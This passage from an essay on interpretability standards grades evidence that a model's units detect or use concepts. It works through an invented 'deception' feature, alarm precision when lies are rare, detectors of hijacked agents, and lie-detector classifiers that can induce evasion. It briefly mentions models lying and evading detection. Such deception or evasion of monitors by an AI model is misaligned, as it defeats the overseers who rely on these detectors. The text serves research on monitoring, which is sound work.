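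Other proposals grade claims by what the evidence shows about the model's computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels. At the lowest, a model's activity contains some information about a feature. At the highest, an account based on the feature predicts how the model will behave in situations researchers did not use to build the account. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals as an example. If a layer's activity predicts whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer represents or computes it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal.

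*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence for several kinds of claim. Selected examples that activate a feature are weak evidence for its label. Correct predictions about new inputs are moderate evidence, and tests with near neighbours and counterexamples are stronger.

These proposals mostly distinguish between what can be inferred from a unit's activity and how the model uses that activity. Except for Herrmann and Levinstein's, they focus less on how many forms of a concept a unit must respond to. The human recordings, by contrast, compare responses to pictures with responses to written and spoken names, but they provide no evidence that the brain uses those responses.

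### Four claims and their tests

The table below is a proposed set of requirements that combines both kinds of standard. No field has adopted it. Each column is a claim about a unit, and the claims become stronger from left to right.

| | Detects a word or visual pattern | Detects a concept in one form | Detects it across named forms | Represents it in a way the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
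| Example | The word "lied" | Deception in English text | Deception in English text, Spanish text and pictures | Deception, when judging whether a seller was honest |
| Held-out stimuli | New sentences with the word | New deceptions on other topics, without the usual words | New deceptions in every named form | New tasks whose answers depend on the concept |
| Near neighbours | Similar spellings and synonyms | Honest mistakes, kept secrets, "lied" where nobody lies | The same kinds of neighbour in every form | Questions about the same input that do not depend on the concept |
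| Random-group control | Random groups of sentences | Random groups of texts | Random groups with the same mix of forms | Random units, changed by the same amount |
| Fixed threshold | Set on other sentences | The same for every topic | Set in one form and kept for the rest | The detection threshold stays the same, as does the size of the change |
| Refuting result | It misses the word in new sentences or responds as readily to lookalikes | It misses most deceptions without the usual words or often responds to near neighbours | It fails in any named form | The right answers change no more than with random units, or unrelated answers change as much |

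Even the claim that a feature represents a particular word can fail. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example in its title. A researcher who compared sentences about coffee only with sentences about tea would miss this error, so the near neighbours have to include words with similar spellings as well as words with similar meanings.

To show that a feature represents a concept rather than a word, a researcher has to rule out explanations based on wording. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge reads ten passages from different documents that strongly activate a feature. The feature passes if one concept explains at least six of them and no rule about surface wording explains the pattern. But all ten passages activated the feature, so this test cannot reveal instances of the concept that fail to activate it. The graded requirements therefore also include a test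 on new instances of the concept, chosen without regard to activation.

The controls have to fit the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical distinction should still respond when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

The random-group control comes from the 2005 recordings. An unrelated unit beats 99 random groups by luck about once in 100 tries. That is acceptable when testing one neuron, but searching an autoencoder with 16,000 features could turn up about 160 that pass by luck. The remedy, also from 2005, is to choose the unit with one set of stimuli and test it with another.

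### Testing detection and use on the same unit

Evidence of detection and evidence of use must come from the same unit. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They tested seven relations, such as a word and its opposite, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They ranked the heads by their effect on the answer, and separately by how consistently their activity grouped prompts by relation across formats. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two rankings had no heads in common in their top 20 and only six in their top 100.

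Vectors for "opposite" built from the two kinds of head also differed in how they steered the model's answer for "salty". The vector from the most influential heads worked well when it came from English questions, but it promoted pieces of French words when it came from French questions and an opening bracket when it came from multiple-choice questions. The vector from the consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points whichever format it came from. The consistent heads therefore come closer to meeting both requirements, although their effect is usually smaller when the formats match.

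A test of use also needs a comparison with the wrong concept. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), one head in a Qwen model looked like a component for clock arithmetic. Restoring its activity after an ablation repaired 82 percent of the damage. Copying its activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition problem's answer by 1.21. But copying from a problem with the same operation as the target raised the log-probability of the source problem's answer by 1.34. The head seems to carry the general context of a prompt, so "addition" would be the wrong label.

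A successful intervention can work through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three numbers. Input A produces the activity (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The later layers output the sum of the second and third numbers, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose a researcher thinks that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the concept. Copying A's activity along this direction into B gives (1, 1, 0), and the output rises to 1, as the researcher predicted.

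But A and B normally differ in output only because of the third number, which the researcher did not change. Ablation gives the same false confirmation, because removing the direction from A leaves (1, −1, 1) and the output falls to 0. The researcher can find the mistake by copying the first and second numbers separately, since neither copy changes the output. The researcher could also notice that the second number is 0 for both inputs, so the intervention has created activity that the model does not produce on its own.

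### Why tolerance is the usual bar

For a claim about several forms, the ladder requires tolerance rather than strict invariance. A monitor has to respond to a lie in Spanish as well as in English, but the two responses don't have to be equally strong. Strict invariance would exclude almost every unit studied so far, including human neurons that respond to both a face and a name. It also takes many more presentations to establish.

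Tolerance alone is not enough, because a tolerant unit may still need a different threshold in each language. The ladder uses a fixed threshold, so it excludes such a unit unless the unit's label includes this difference.

Strict invariance is still worth claiming separately because it matters when the strength of a response has its own meaning, for instance if a company treats a response of 9 as a more serious lie than a response of 4. Baker and colleagues add that an invariant state can serve more purposes inside a system, because later stages do not have to remove the effects of form. To support this stronger claim, a researcher would choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and run an equivalence test.

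### A feature labelled "deception"

Suppose a researcher finds a feature automatically labelled "deception" in a model that processes text and pictures. The researcher tests whether the feature responds whenever an input presents a deception as having really happened. Using separate English texts, the researcher sets the activation threshold so that 2 percent of ordinary texts without deception exceed it, then keeps it fixed. The researcher tests each form of input with 100 new deceptions and 100 near neighbours.

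The researcher also sets the pass marks in advance. In every form that the label names, the 95 percent confidence interval has to lie above 0.5 for deceptions and below 0.2 for near neighbours. These numbers are a choice, and a safety monitor would need stricter ones. The invented results are:

| Form | Deceptions detected | 95 percent interval | Near neighbours flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, with words such as "lied" | 0.92 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.08 |
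| English paraphrases without such words | 0.61 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.04 |
| Pictures | 0.35 | 0.26–0.45 | 0.03 |

The feature detects more than the word "lied". It responds to most of the paraphrases, and the near neighbours in the top row contain the word but describe no deception, as in "He never lied to her". But explicit words clearly help, since the hit rate falls from 0.92 to 0.61 without them. The feature passes for English and Spanish text but fails for pictures.

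The random-group control would not have revealed this failure. A feature that detects 35 percent of pictured deceptions and only 3 percent of near neighbours would easily outscore 99 random groups of the same pictures, even though it misses about two in three of the pictured deceptions.

The average hit rate for the four forms, 0.65, can mislead because it suggests that the feature detects most deceptions in any form. An average over all the test items can mislead even more. If 700 of 1,000 deceptions were English sentences with explicit words and each other form had 100, the overall hit rate would be 0.81. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns simulated research samples, points out that the largest groups of people dominate an overall score, and it recommends reporting the worst group's result beside the average.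 Researchers who test concepts could likewise report the worst form's result beside the average.

The worst measured result tends to understate a feature's true performance, and more so when more forms are tested. Suppose a feature's true hit rate is 0.70 in every form and each form has 25 test items. By luck alone, the lowest of four measured rates will be about 0.61 on average, and the lowest of 20 about 0.53. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows the same effect in image classifiers and suggests using the worst few groups instead of only one. A researcher can also report the number of items and the interval for each form, then retest the worst form with new items. In the worked example, the whole interval for pictures lies below 0.5, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the low rate.

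The worst form also depends on how the researcher divides the forms. The table separates English sentences with explicit words from those without, but it has only one row for Spanish. Suppose half of the Spanish sentences contain words such as "mentir" (to lie) and the feature detects 92 percent of these, as it does in English. It would then detect only 48 percent of the rest, and Spanish paraphrases would probably fail the test.

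The claim that the model uses the feature needs its own experiment. Suppose the model normally calls 90 of 100 deceptive sellers dishonest, and still calls 88 dishonest after the researcher ablates the feature. Ablating random features of similar size leaves between 87 and 90. There would be no evidence that the model uses this feature to judge sellers, though another feature might serve the same function. DeLeeuw and colleagues similarly found that steering deception features did not stop the lying in their party game.

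The data support a label such as "deception described in English or Spanish text; weaker without explicit words (untested in Spanish); misses most pictures; no known effect on output". This is longer than "deception", but an engineer who reads it will know not to use the feature on pictures. The feature has not yet been tested on the model's own lies, because all the inputs were things the model read or saw.

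### How many alarms would be correct

Even a feature that passes in every form can make a poor alarm if deception is rare. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 conversations and the model deceives the customer in one out of every thousand. The feature detects 90 percent of deceptions and wrongly responds to 2 percent of other conversations:

| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With deception | 100 | 90 |
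| Without deception | 99,900 | 1,998 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, about 4 percent, are correct. In general, if H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and π the share of cases that involve deception, the share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) uses this formula to argue that precision is a property of the collection of cases, not of the detector. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest conversations, the same feature would have a precision of 98 percent. The ROC area does not depend on how common deception is, so it cannot show that precision falls when deception is rare.

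Detectors of hijacked AI agents, whose instructions an attacker has replaced, show how large the gap can be. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had an ROC area of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80 percent of attacks, only 7.6 percent of its alerts would be correct if 2 percent of the agents' runs were attacks, and 0.4 percent if one run in a thousand was. Near neighbours also lowered precision. With attacks at 2 percent, it was 11.7 percent when all the other runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all were hard cases. A false-alarm rate measured on easy inputs therefore doesn't carry over to harder ones.

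If the company lowered the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, 47 percent of the alarms would be correct, a figure that *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) also gives for a defence with these rates. But raising the threshold to do this would usually reduce the hit rate too. The same paper suggests checking only the decisions that matter most, where deception may be more common. If the company monitored only conversations about safety defects and the model lied in one of every 50, the feature's alarms would be correct 48 percent of the time at the original threshold. Whether that is good enough depends on how the company responds to an alarm, because wrongly cutting off a customer does more harm than having someone reread a transcript.

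A unit can detect a concept even if its precision is low. One critic of Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature objected that most of its activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Suppose a feature responds to 90 percent of passages about the bridge and to one in 10,000 other passages. If one passage in 100,000 is about the bridge, only about 8 percent of the feature's activations will be on passages about the bridge, even though it is 9,000 times more likely to respond to such a passage than to any other. Researchers need to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

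### Whether any unit could pass

Many units should pass the lower rungs of these requirements, since most of the interpretable features that Tian and colleagues tested responded to more than half of their new texts. This is evidence against the objection that the requirements are too strict for any unit to meet. If they were, they could not distinguish good labels from bad ones.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) identified features for five personality traits using 500 pairs of contrasting texts per trait. After a language model reworded all the texts, all five features passed the same selection thresholds again. The conscientiousness feature was active on 349 of the reworded texts that showed the trait and 20 of those that did not. If there were 500 of each, these rates are 70 and 4 percent, which would also meet the pass marks in the worked example. The openness feature was active on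 208 and 113, or 42 and 23 percent, and would fail, so the pass marks can separate features that the original thresholds treated alike. However, the reworded texts are not fully independent of the originals used to choose the features, and the control texts may not have included near neighbours.

Higher requirements are harder to meet, but a unit that fails them keeps any narrower label supported by the tests it has passed. For example, we can still describe the Halle Berry neuron as responding to photographs and drawings of her and to her written name, even though nobody has tested the neuron's effect on behaviour.

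Researchers should also try each test on a unit that ought to pass. Quirke checked the copying method on internal states that other researchers had already shown to carry a task into a new prompt, and it detected them. Quirke warns that this does not prove the method would detect every kind of state. For the ladder, a feature for French text would be a good first trial, because French text is easy to label and text in similar languages, such as Italian and Catalan, is easy to find. If that feature failed, the pass marks might be wrong.

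### Groups of units

Another objection is that single units are the wrong thing to test. Barez and colleagues note that a model may encode a concept such as refusal across several layers and components, so any one feature is only part of the representation. Groups of units are often better detectors than single units. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that classifiers using many parts of a model's activity caught more sabotage than a separate AI monitor when both had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

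The ladder can accommodate this objection because a classifier with fixed weights turns a group's activity into one number, which a researcher can test like the activity of a single unit. The weights must stay the same in every form. If two languages share only their population geometry, each may need its own weights, and the group would then not qualify as one detector.

A group of features also needs stricter controls than a single feature, because it has more ways to fit the data by accident. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 autoencoder features whose labels mentioned lying or deceit, summarized each feature's activity over a response by its maximum, minimum and mean, and trained a classifier on the results. If the classifier received all three summaries, it had 4,794 inputs. A linear classifier with that many inputs can perfectly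 separate almost any set of up to 4,795 texts into two classes, even if the classes were assigned at random. Its accuracy on the training texts would therefore not show that the features represent lying.

The researchers tested their classifier on separate responses, where it caught most of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If one response in a thousand were a lie, at least a third of its alarms would be correct, compared with 4 percent for the single feature in the worked example. But catching more than 99 percent of the lies raised the false-alarm rate above 10 percent, at which point about 1 percent of the alarms would be correct.

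This is good evidence that the group detects lies like those in that collection. Supporting a claim about several forms of lying would require training the weights on some forms and testing them, unchanged, on others. Even then, the label would apply to the weighted sum, not to each feature in it. Some of the 1,598 features may respond to lies, some to talk about lying and some only to the word "lie", and the classifier's success does not show which features do which.
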